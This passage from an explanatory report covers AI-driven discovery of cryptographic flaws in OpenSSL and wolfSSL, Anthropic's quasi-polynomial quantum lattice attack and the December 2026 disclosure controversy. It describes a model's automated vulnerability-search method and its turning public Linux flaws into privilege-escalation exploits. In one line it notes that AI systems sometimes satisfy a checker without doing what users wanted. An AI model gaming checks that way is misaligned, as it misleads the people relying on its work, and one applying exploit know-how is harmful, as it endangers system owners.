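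AISLE's system also wrote patches, and OpenSSL accepted them for 10 of the first 20 flaws the company found, sometimes with small changes. Fort credits AISLE with the fix for the flaw that it shared with Anthropic, while OpenSSL also credits Gaynor. AISLE sells this system, so OpenSSL's records are the better source where the accounts differ.

### Memory errors and cryptographic errors

Most of the 12 flaws from January were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it has reserved, or follows an invalid address. These errors usually crash the program, so an attacker can shut down a service but not read its messages. The flaw rated High was more serious because an attacker without any key could crash the program and might be able to run code on the machine. OpenSSL copied part of an incoming message into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit, and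 before checking who had sent the message.

Only two of the 12 flaws weakened the cryptographic protection itself. One was in code for OCB, a mode of operation for AES, not in AES itself. On some hardware, the code left the bytes after the last full 16-byte block unencrypted and did not detect changes to them. In a 35-byte message, this affected the last three bytes. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low because it affects only programs that call certain low-level functions directly, and web encryption doesn't use OCB.

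The seven flaws from June that Anthropic found were different because they all weakened the protection. OpenSSL rated two as Moderate and five as Low. The table shows four of the seven.

| Error | What an attacker could do | Severity | Why few systems are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function ignored the value that should make each encryption different | Read or forge messages | Moderate | OpenSSL advises programmers not to use this function |
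| A typo put the wrong certificate into a chain of trust | Replace the certificate on which all the others depend | Low | The attacker already needs special credentials |
| The code accepted an authentication key of only one byte | Forge a file with a 1 in 256 chance of success | Low | The service must rely on passwords to authenticate such files |
| The code tested a key against a number supplied by the other side | Recover a private key after a few exchanges | Low | Few systems use this type of key for long periods |

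Errors like these are harder to find automatically than memory errors. Fuzzing, a standard technique, runs a program on millions of random inputs to see whether it crashes. A program that checks the wrong certificate doesn't crash, so noticing the error requires knowing what the check is for.

### Claude Mythos Preview and wolfSSL

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, its researchers described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) how they had used the model to search for flaws. They placed a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies then read different files, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote reports. Another copy filtered out reports of trivial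 flaws.

Carlini and colleagues write that the model found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, in their code for TLS (the protocol that protects web traffic), AES-GCM (a common way of using AES) and SSH (used to log in to remote machines). Some would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt communications. All the weaknesses came from mistakes in implementing the algorithms. They single out three flaws as important. One was critical and let an attacker bypass certificate checks. It became public on the morning of the post. The other two still had no patch, so the post gives no details of them.

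An account from wolfSSL, which develops the library of the same name, gives this statement some support. The company says that Mythos found flaws that led to eight entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and that version 5.9.1 fixes them. It already used fuzzing, outside audits, its own AI tools and other models, including Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus, on which it spent thousands of dollars a month. None of these had found the eight flaws.

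wolfSSL's account is the closest thing to a comparison with existing methods, and the company had little reason to exaggerate flaws in its own code. But wolfSSL doesn't say how much computing time Mythos used, and a larger search might explain part of the difference. It also doesn't give the severity of the flaws in this account.

### Searching a model of a protocol

Some flaws lie in the order of a protocol's messages, so a programmer can follow the protocol exactly and still produce an insecure system. To look for these flaws with formal protocol analysis, an analyst writes a simplified model that lists the messages and the steps each honest party takes. The analyst also states a goal, such as "if Bob finishes a session with Alice, then Alice started a session with Bob".

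The attacker in the model controls the network and can read, block, replay and recombine messages, but can't decrypt anything without the key. A program such as Tamarin then searches for an attack on the modeled protocol, meaning a run that violates the goal. It may find one, prove that none exists, or keep searching without reaching an answer.

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in which two people prove who they are by exchanging random numbers encrypted with each other's public keys. If Alice starts a session with Mallory, who is dishonest, Mallory can pass her messages on to Bob and use her answers to convince Bob that he is talking to Alice, without breaking the encryption. Gavin Lowe published this attack in 1995 and showed a year later that an automatic search could find it. Adding Bob's name to one message fixes the protocol.

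Writing a formal model of a protocol takes expertise, and a language model could help. *CryptoFormalEval* (Curaba, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on new protocols with deliberate flaws, created so that language models could not have seen the answers in training. Each language model had to describe the protocol in Tamarin's language, run the search and report an attack, which a program then checked.

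This arrangement makes it less likely that a plausible but false attack from a language model will be accepted. But Tamarin can't check whether its input matches the real protocol. If the language model leaves out a message or gives the attacker too little power, Tamarin may produce a security proof that doesn't apply to the real protocol. The test used language models from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to what current ones could do. Later models have shown a related skill with written proofs. For example, Mythos 5 found the false statement in KINDI's proof.

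A correct proof covers only what the analyst modeled. Symbolic Software (2026) reports 16 bugs in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formally verified cryptography, some of them in the formal specifications. Five were in its software for TLS and small devices, including a function that rejected 75 percent of valid signatures and a client that did not check certificates. Earlier research on formal verification had studied one of the projects examined.

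### How to count flaws

A count of confirmed flaws should come with a count of false reports. Suppose one system files 12 reports and all are real, while another files 1,200 and 24 are real. The second system finds twice as many flaws, but the maintainers have to read 50 reports to find each one. AISLE notes that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its rewards for reporting flaws because of a flood of AI-generated spam, while AISLE was sending it five genuine reports.

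Memory errors are easy to confirm, because a checking tool shows whether the program went outside its reserved memory. Anthropic reported 112 such errors that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser, and all were real. Carlini and colleagues have no equally reliable check for logic errors, which include most of the flaws that weaken cryptographic protection. A low rate of false reports for memory errors therefore doesn't show that the rate is low for cryptographic flaws.

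Anthropic had outside experts review 198 of Mythos's reports. They agreed with the model's severity rating exactly in 89 percent of cases and to within one level in 98 percent. These figures cover all kinds of software and don't show how many of the reports were false.

Only three of the 60 OpenSSL flaws fixed in 2026 were rated High, and none were rated Critical. SecurityWeek counted one High flaw in all of 2025, so serious flaws have also become more frequent, but the numbers are too small to establish a trend.

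OpenSSL's maintainers and outside scorers ranked two flaws in opposite order. OpenSSL rated the flaw that AISLE and Anthropic both found as Low, because an attacker could exploit it only in narrow conditions, but the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 9.1 out of 10, which counts as critical. The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) reports that the September 2026 flaw, which OpenSSL rated High, got only 8.2 on the same scale. A company can make its results look more serious by quoting whichever scale gives the higher rating.

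Comparing AI with human auditors is harder. AI systems found flaws from 1998 that had survived more than 25 years of human review, which suggests that they do something auditors had not done, or had not done thoroughly enough. But nobody had given a human team the same time and money to search the same code. People also continue to find serious flaws. Laurent Gaffie of Secorizon reported the high-severity flaw from September 2026, and The Hacker News does not mention any use of AI.

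A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe. AISLE says it found six flaws in curl after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none. Fort argues from such cases that the software and expertise around a model matter more than the model. At wolfSSL, a newer model found flaws that the company's own AI tools had missed, which suggests the opposite. The two accounts involve different code and different amounts of effort, so comparing them doesn't show which matters more.

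Only one of the 12 OpenSSL flaws in January had more than one independent finder. In August, four of the nine did, including all three rated Moderate. The more often separate teams find the same flaw, the more likely an attacker could also find it before it is patched.

### How far a patch reaches

OpenSSL took 44 days to release a fix for the High-severity flaw from January and 43 days for the one from September 2026. The fix for the flaw that AISLE and Anthropic both found took three months, and Anthropic reported that flaw two months after AISLE did. wolfSSL says it fixes flaws an average of 36 hours after they are reported. Maintainers may find it hard to keep these times short. Anthropic wrote in July that models now find so many bugs that the people who check and fix them struggle to keep up.

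A patch protects only those who install it, and some users can't get it for free. OpenSSL stopped providing public security fixes for version 3.0 on September 7, 2026. Three weeks later, it released fixes for the High-severity flaw in 3.0 and two older versions only to customers who pay for support. Patches also show attackers where the flaw was. In a test on Linux, Carlini and colleagues had Mythos choose 40 publicly known flaws and try to turn each into a working attack that gives an ordinary user full control of the system. It succeeded with more than half.

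Still, an update can fix any of these flaws without changing the algorithm. A practical break of AES would force programmers to replace the cipher itself in every product, including chips that can't be updated, and attackers could still decrypt any AES-encrypted traffic they had recorded.

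## A theoretical quantum attack on lattice encryption

A software update cannot repair a weakness in the mathematical problem behind an algorithm. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers about the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST standardized in August 2024. One gives a quantum algorithm for some of these problems, with a running time that grows far more slowly than cryptographers had thought possible. The other three strengthen the case for a less efficient type of lattice encryption. An unreleased Claude model found the results.

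ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Keegan Ryan (2026) of the security company Trail of Bits lists Chrome, Safari, Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH among the programs that support ML-KEM. About 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network uses it, according to Martin. ML-DSA is less common so far. Key agreement was more urgent, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a large quantum computer exists.

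Anthropic shared drafts with cryptographers and the US government on November 16. Over the next two weeks rumors spread, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. During this time cryptographers founded the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) (Otto, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, November 29, 2026). Its 21 members come from universities and companies but serve in a personal capacity. They review new attacks and advise on how to disclose them. Several members had received Anthropic's drafts.

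Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts that the main paper's title leaked after a cryptocurrency executive who had been briefed posted a hash of it, so that he could later prove he had known the title. Someone else then had two AI models guess plausible titles until one of the guesses matched the hash. A hash can't hide a text that outsiders are able to guess, so this didn't require an attack on the hash function.

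### Structured and unstructured lattices

In the basic form of learning with errors, which the transformer experiments attacked, every equation has its own list of random numbers, so the lattice is unstructured. Hiding 512 secret numbers in 512 equations takes 512 lists of 512 numbers, or 262,144 numbers.

A structured scheme derives many lists from one. Starting from (3, 1, 4, 2), it can shift every number one place to the right and move the last one to the front with its sign reversed. This gives (−2, 3, 1, 4), and repeating the step gives (−4, −2, 3, 1) and then (−1, −4, −2, 3). Mathematicians call the arithmetic behind this rule a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. The length of the list, four in this example, is the ring's degree, n.

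ML-KEM and ML-DSA arrange lists of 256 numbers in a small grid, which makes the lattice a "module lattice". ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, has a two-by-two grid, so 1,024 numbers replace 262,144. Cryptographers call the number of blocks in the secret the rank, k, which is two for ML-KEM-512, three for ML-KEM-768 and four for ML-KEM-1024.

The regularity saves space and time but might also help an attacker, although until now it had not helped anyone attack ML-KEM. The designers of Kyber wrote that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice", in a passage that the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted in June. Security estimates therefore assume that a structured lattice is as hard to attack as an unstructured one of the same size. Aaronson had asked why NIST would "dance on the ledge" instead of accepting larger keys, and never got a fully convincing answer.

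Anthropic's algorithm exploits the structure in certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of structured LWE. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream systems that use either structured or unstructured lattices.

### What quasi-polynomial means

Quasi-polynomial growth lies between polynomial growth, such as n³, and exponential growth, such as 2^n. The exponent of n grows with n, whereas in a polynomial it is fixed, but it grows only as fast as some power of the logarithm of n. An example is n^(log₂ n).

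| n | Polynomial: n³ | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log n) | Exponential: 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2^12 | 2^16 | 2^16 |
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |

Doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 8 in the polynomial column, by about 131,000 in the quasi-polynomial column, and by 2^256 in the exponential column. A slightly larger key therefore adds an enormous amount of security against an exponential attack, but much less against a quasi-polynomial one.

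The second row uses the standards' n = 256 and gives 2^64 operations, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker. But that figure assumes that the exponent is exactly log n. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as n^(poly(k) · log n), leaving out less important factors. Here poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k, and it multiplies the log n in the exponent. For a fixed rank it is a constant, so the usual notation, n^O(log n), hides it.

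### Why the attack is slower at real sizes

Whether the attack is useful depends on that constant. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Since n^(log n) is 2^64 at n = 256, the constant multiplying the exponent must be about 16 or more, taking the formula at face value. NIST intends ML-KEM-512 to be at least as hard to break as AES-128. For the attack to take only 2^128 operations, the constant would have to fall to 2.

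An attack can be better in theory and worse in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/2) operations and a new one takes n^(20 log n).

| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,380 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^5,120 |

The new attack becomes faster than the old one somewhere between n = 4,096 and n = 8,192, but both are infeasible at that size, so the speedup could never be of practical use. Computer scientists call such an algorithm "galactic", and CIRG uses the word for Anthropic's attack. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) says the attack would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run.

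CIRG used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate how many operations it would take, so the figure could be far off. But even if the true exponent were only a third of the estimated one, the attack would take more than 2^333 operations, each of which requires far more resources on a quantum computer than on an ordinary one.

The improvement applies as the degree n increases, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising the rank k, which makes the attack harder. The amount of computation the attack needs is exponential in a polynomial of k. If that polynomial were k², for example, doubling the rank by moving from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 would quadruple the exponent. This dependence on rank also fits with the lack of progress on unstructured lattices, which one can regard as module lattices with degree 1 and a rank in the hundreds.

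Aaronson's assessment changed when this detail came out. Before the paper appeared, he wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum encryption "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which he called the dependence on rank the most important new information. The effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve that dependence.

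Aaronson had also pointed out that constants often improve. Here the constant is in the exponent, so ordinary savings hardly matter. Making the attack a trillion times faster would lower an exponent of 1,000 only to 960. The attack on HAWK lowered exponents by less than half, while this one would need a reduction of at least 87 percent. But HAWK's designers and others had spent years refining the earlier attacks, whereas this algorithm is new, and first versions often leave a lot to improve. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect better versions soon, but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

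A separate attack on structured LWE needs only an ordinary computer. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives it from OpenAI's October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so the attack has no advantage at any practical size.

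### What the Lean proofs establish

Nobody can test the quantum attack by running it, so the evidence for it is a mathematical proof. Anthropic published its proofs both as ordinary papers and in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. This removes most of the doubt about the reasoning, which specialists would otherwise have needed weeks or months to check. The seven-round AES attack, which nobody can run either, had no such proof.

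A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor point out in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that the formal statement may not mean what the reader thinks it means. Suppose a paper claims that one program can factor every n-digit number in n³ steps. A careless formal version might read: "For every n-digit number, there is a program that prints its factors in n³ steps." This version is true, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of it, but it is worthless because for each number there is a program with the factors already written into it.

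Mistakes can be subtler when the statement concerns a quantum algorithm, because someone has to define in Lean what a quantum computer can do, what counts as a step and how often the algorithm may fail. In April 2024, members of the Lean community (2024) discussed formalizing an earlier quantum result with consequences for cryptography. One thought Lean was not yet equipped to reason about quantum algorithms. Another suspected the hardest part would be showing that the non-quantum steps ran in polynomial time. Whoever formalized Anthropic's algorithm therefore probably had to write many of these definitions, and a reader has to check them along with the theorem.

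According to Martin, Anthropic says that only AI models have compared its formal statements with the papers. It also published a list of places where the two differ. Richard DeMillo links to this list in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) and warns that a Lean theorem can be formally correct without being equivalent to every published claim. Human reviewers can start with the list, but they still need to look for differences that the models missed.

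Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) treats Lean code as real evidence, but recommends that readers run some tests before relying on code written by an AI system. One reason is that AI systems sometimes satisfy a checker without doing what their users wanted. Another is that Lean had a bug earlier in 2026 that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs.

One person can compare a theorem with a paper, which is much less work than checking the whole proof. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that the Lean statement expressed the intended result correctly but gave a weaker bound on the running time than the paper. That bound was still enough to refute the hypothesis. A similar difference in Anthropic's case could change how fast the attack's computing requirements grow without making the theorem false.

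The first public assessments of the lattice papers, from CIRG, Trail of Bits and Aaronson, cover the resources the attack needs and how widely it applies. None describes comparing the formal statements with the papers. Their conclusion about present-day security doesn't depend on that comparison, because the attack is impractical even if the statements match the papers exactly.

### What the reviewers recommend

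Anthropic said that the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company still counts them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. Anthropic also tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. CIRG is more cautious about the future, and its position is easier to defend, because Anthropic's own failed attempts to improve the attack can't rule out an improvement by someone else.

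CIRG sees the other findings as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices against quantum computers. Some of that evidence is new theory, which anyone can examine. The rest is a null result from Anthropic, which looked for better attacks and found none. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each.

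Ryan advises organizations that already use ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because hurriedly changing keys or algorithms could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack. Ryan still wants cryptographers to reassess the strength of the keys, a task that could take weeks or months. The assessment should include FN-DSA, the standard based on Falcon, because it uses the same type of ring, with degrees of 512 and 1,024.

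CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption. Delay would leave data protected by older systems such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. CIRG also advises new users to choose the highest security level their application can support. For ML-KEM, that means a higher rank, which steeply increases the resources this particular attack needs.

CIRG also encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics. Most current uses of ML-KEM already pair it with an older algorithm, and Aaronson gives this as one reason there is no immediate danger. The pairing protects against an unexpected attack by an ordinary computer. It would not help against Anthropic's algorithm, because a quantum computer large enough to run it could also break the older algorithm. Protecting against the quantum attack would require a second post-quantum scheme that doesn't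 use lattices. NIST has chosen one, HQC, as a backup standard for key agreement.

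## Findings that AI companies reported but did not publish

Two days after Anthropic released the lattice papers, the US government announced that AI companies had made other discoveries that affect cryptography now in use. Neither the companies nor the government has published these discoveries, so outsiders cannot examine them as they can examine how much computation the lattice attack needs. The public evidence consists of official statements, the companies' plans for their own systems, and news reports that rely on unnamed sources.

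### The rumors about RSA-2048

*How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) traces the rumors to a November 26 *Nature* story about a possible cryptographic breakthrough. Over the next few days, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to a forthcoming statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, and people on X claimed that an AI laboratory had broken 2048-bit RSA, which banks and many other businesses use. Elon Musk replied to one such claim that he had "heard this from a few people".

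On November 30, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told Reuters that its cryptographers were intensively reviewing a claim that RSA-2048 encryption had been cracked, and that it would not comment further until they finished. According to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026), no laboratory had made the claim publicly and security experts doubted it.

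An agency may review even a claim that is probably false, because it would matter if true. But the headline of Tangermann (2026), *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, turned the German review into a warning that someone might have cracked RSA. Knodel points out that people also took the founding of the review group as a sign of catastrophe. Anthropic's lattice papers, which appeared the same day, explained the group's forthcoming statement but had nothing to do with RSA. A laboratory that could break RSA-2048 could prove it by factoring a number chosen by someone else, and none offered such proof.

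### The statements of December 2 to 5

On December 2, the US National Security Agency, the White House's cyber office and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the three agencies judged that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

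The same day, the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum encryption faster. Its guidance lists several encryption methods to find and remove. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA does not describe these methods as broken or weakened, and that it already doesn't approve any of them for such networks. The list therefore does not identify which algorithms the discoveries affect.

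A few hours later, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice in a joint statement. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on X, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that the company could not yet give all the details, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026).

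On December 3, NIST said in a short statement that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon set earlier dates for retiring older algorithms. Soghoian (2026) objects in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST named no algorithms and seemed to be discussing only the research Anthropic had published.

At first, outsiders could not tell whether the agencies had also meant the lattice papers. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, observed that the NSA had not said whether the private disclosures went beyond what was already public. The answer came on December 5 in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI. The two companies make these claims:

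- In recent months, each company's researchers, working separately, discovered weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while they were testing unreleased models.
- The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and are as old as the algorithms.
- They are not an immediate threat to the public.
- They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.
- They have no connection with the lattice papers.
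- The government was referring to these weaknesses on December 2.

If the second claim is right, programmers can't remove the weaknesses by correcting their code, although they could remove the flaws in OpenSSL that way. The fourth claim covers only the unpublished findings. The lattice attack does apply to two of NIST's standards but is far too slow to break them.

### What is not public

| Question | Public answer by December 7 |
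|---|---|
| Which algorithms do the findings affect? | "Some" of those in use, but none of NIST's post-quantum standards |
| How much computation, data and memory would an attack need? | None |
| Has anyone run an attack to the end? | None |
| Would an attack need a quantum computer? | None |
| Did both companies find the same weakness? | They found weaknesses "separately" |
| How did the models find them? | The companies are withholding their methods |
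| When did they find them? | "In recent months"; the companies are withholding exact dates |
| Who outside the companies and the government has checked them? | None |

The most important of these gaps is how much computing power an attack would need. Cryptographers could use "weakness" for a practical attack or for one that would need more computing power than anyone could ever have. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government have explained whether the findings only weaken some mathematical assumptions or completely break the affected standards.

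Journalists have drawn different conclusions from the same few facts. Johnson reads the joint statement as suggesting that the companies' technology isn't close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is not very informative without a figure for the computing power, because enough of it would also break AES-128 by exhaustive search.

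### How strong the evidence is

People tend to believe a statement more when it harms the person making it. This partly applies to the NSA's warning, because the agency collects foreign communications and a public warning encourages its targets to improve their encryption. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti also called the warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

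The argument is weaker for the AI companies. Announcing that their models can find weaknesses in the internet's cryptography invited regulation, but it also advertised the models' capabilities. Knodel, writing before the December 5 statement, complained that the incentives to hype AI conflict with responsible communication about security.

The number of organizations involved makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Eight companies signed the December 2 statement, but they endorsed the advice to migrate, which would be sensible even without a new discovery. The three agencies consulted the companies that had reported the findings, so their assessment is not fully independent. The joint statement leaves open whether those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, found the same weakness. If they did, each has in effect replicated the other's work. If they found different ones, each finding is supported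 only by one company's report and whatever checking the government did.

The companies' plans are better evidence than their statements, because replacing encryption throughout a large company is expensive and can go wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish replacing the encryption in their own systems several years from now. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

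| Organization | What the deadline covers | Deadline | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Key agreement in its most important systems | 2030 | June 2026 |
| US government | Signatures in its most important systems | 2031 | June 2026 |
| US government | Full migration by its agencies | 2035 | June 2026 |
| Google | Recommended date for migration | 2029 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 | December 2026 |

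The new date, less than seven months after the announcement, suggests that people who know the findings take them seriously, but it doesn't show that a practical attack exists. A company might hurry because of a theoretical attack that it expects others to improve, since eavesdroppers may already be recording its traffic. The companies have so far only promised to migrate by then, and outsiders can't yet check whether they will.

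Other motives could explain some of the government's haste. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the advisory came shortly before a January 1 deadline in the NSA's existing migration plan. An executive order in June had already directed agencies to speed up. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China could steal the laboratories' work, and that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

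Outsiders confirmed Anthropic's attack on HAWK but refuted the faster one that human researchers had claimed. They could read the work in both cases, whereas only a small group can check the unpublished findings for errors.

Both companies therefore probably found real weaknesses, but there is hardly any basis for judging how serious they are. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. That advice is reasonable, since the new algorithms protect against quantum computers regardless of what the companies found.

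### The dispute over withholding the findings

The simplest reason for secrecy is that many systems still use the affected cryptography, and their owners need time to replace it. Before any of the December statements, the cryptographer Yu Yu told *Nature* that a company with a practical attack should announce that the attack exists, withhold the details and give the world time to migrate. Anthropic and OpenAI have done roughly this, although neither has claimed to have a practical attack. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Knodel argues more generally that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that speculation can damage trust in secure communications more than the flaws do.

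Even naming an affected algorithm could help an attacker by showing them where to look. Knowing where to look may have helped the researcher who reached results similar to Anthropic's on HAWK later the same week.

Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the secrecy is doing harm. Without reliable information, people panic and may rush to replace their encryption without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000. A rushed migration costs more and can take important systems offline. The December 2 announcement also caused a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Investors had to react without knowing whether the findings affected bitcoin.

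Soghoian also distrusts the NSA's position, because an agency that breaks codes benefits when weaknesses stay secret. Only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. If it did and kept quiet to exploit them, everyone else lost years in which they could have migrated calmly. Soghoian raises this only as a possibility and offers no evidence that it happened. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

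### The reported pause in research

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may also have stopped looking for new findings. Reuters reported on December 6 that all three had paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Its two anonymous sources said that Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether all the laboratories agreed. No company has confirmed the pause. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI declined to comment beyond the joint statement.

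According to the same sources, the NSA is considering broader rules:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work.
- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would be the first to see any significant codebreaking result.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Mandatory clearances would be the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

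Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide how this research proceeds and "who sees what when", because codebreaking is a huge national security issue. But he also said any restriction would face a difficulty, because researchers who design new algorithms have to look for attacks on them, and those attacks may also work on older algorithms. A rule against looking for attacks would therefore make it harder to develop replacements.

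In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argue that research should continue because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and because cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that major companies and independent experts say controls on this research would harm national security.

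How much of their lead the American laboratories lose in a pause depends on how far ahead they are, and estimates vary. One of Reuters' sources cited a lag of 90 days for China's models. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Nic Carter puts the lag at six to nine months, and Mowshowitz puts it at about twelve. Anthropic's reported pause of nearly two months would use up about two thirds of a three-month lead, but about a sixth of a twelve-month one.

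Mowshowitz accepts that a pause can be worthwhile if the consequences of a discovery are bad enough, because nobody can steal an attack that nobody has developed. But general AI progress would continue to make codebreaking easier for everyone during the pause, and defenders would know less about which algorithms are likely to fail. If the laboratories later resumed the work with much stronger models, they might find many weaknesses at once, leaving little time to respond to each.

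Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Safeguards had already kept two models out of CryptanalysisBench. Stronger safeguards would make it harder for independent researchers to measure what the best models can do, unless the companies give them special access.

### What outsiders could check

Independent cryptographers could review the findings in confidence, as members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group did with the lattice papers, and publish their conclusions without revealing the methods. They could state whether the reasoning is correct, roughly how many operations an attack would need, and whether the two companies found the same weakness. The number of operations would largely show whether the attack is practical.

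An outside group can test a practical attack more simply by generating new keys, giving the company only the information an attacker would have, and checking whether it returns the secret keys. This proves that the attack works without revealing the method. The group would learn which algorithm the attack breaks, but it could keep the name confidential. The test can't confirm a theoretical attack, because nobody could finish running the attack.

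A company could also publish a hash of its full manuscript now and the manuscript later. This would prove that the text had not changed in between, but not that it was correct. The company would need to add a long random string before hashing, so that nobody could recover the contents by guessing, as someone did with the title of the lattice paper.

Confidential review helps the public only if the reviewers are allowed to publish their conclusions. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the current findings have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. The proposed clearances could also exclude many qualified reviewers. One of Reuters' sources said that the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and bar them from it. Anthropic sent its attack on HAWK to the scheme's designers, some of them in the Netherlands, weeks before announcing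 it. Under a clearance rule, Anthropic might have needed the government's permission to send it.

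## How to design an evaluation of dangerous cryptographic capability

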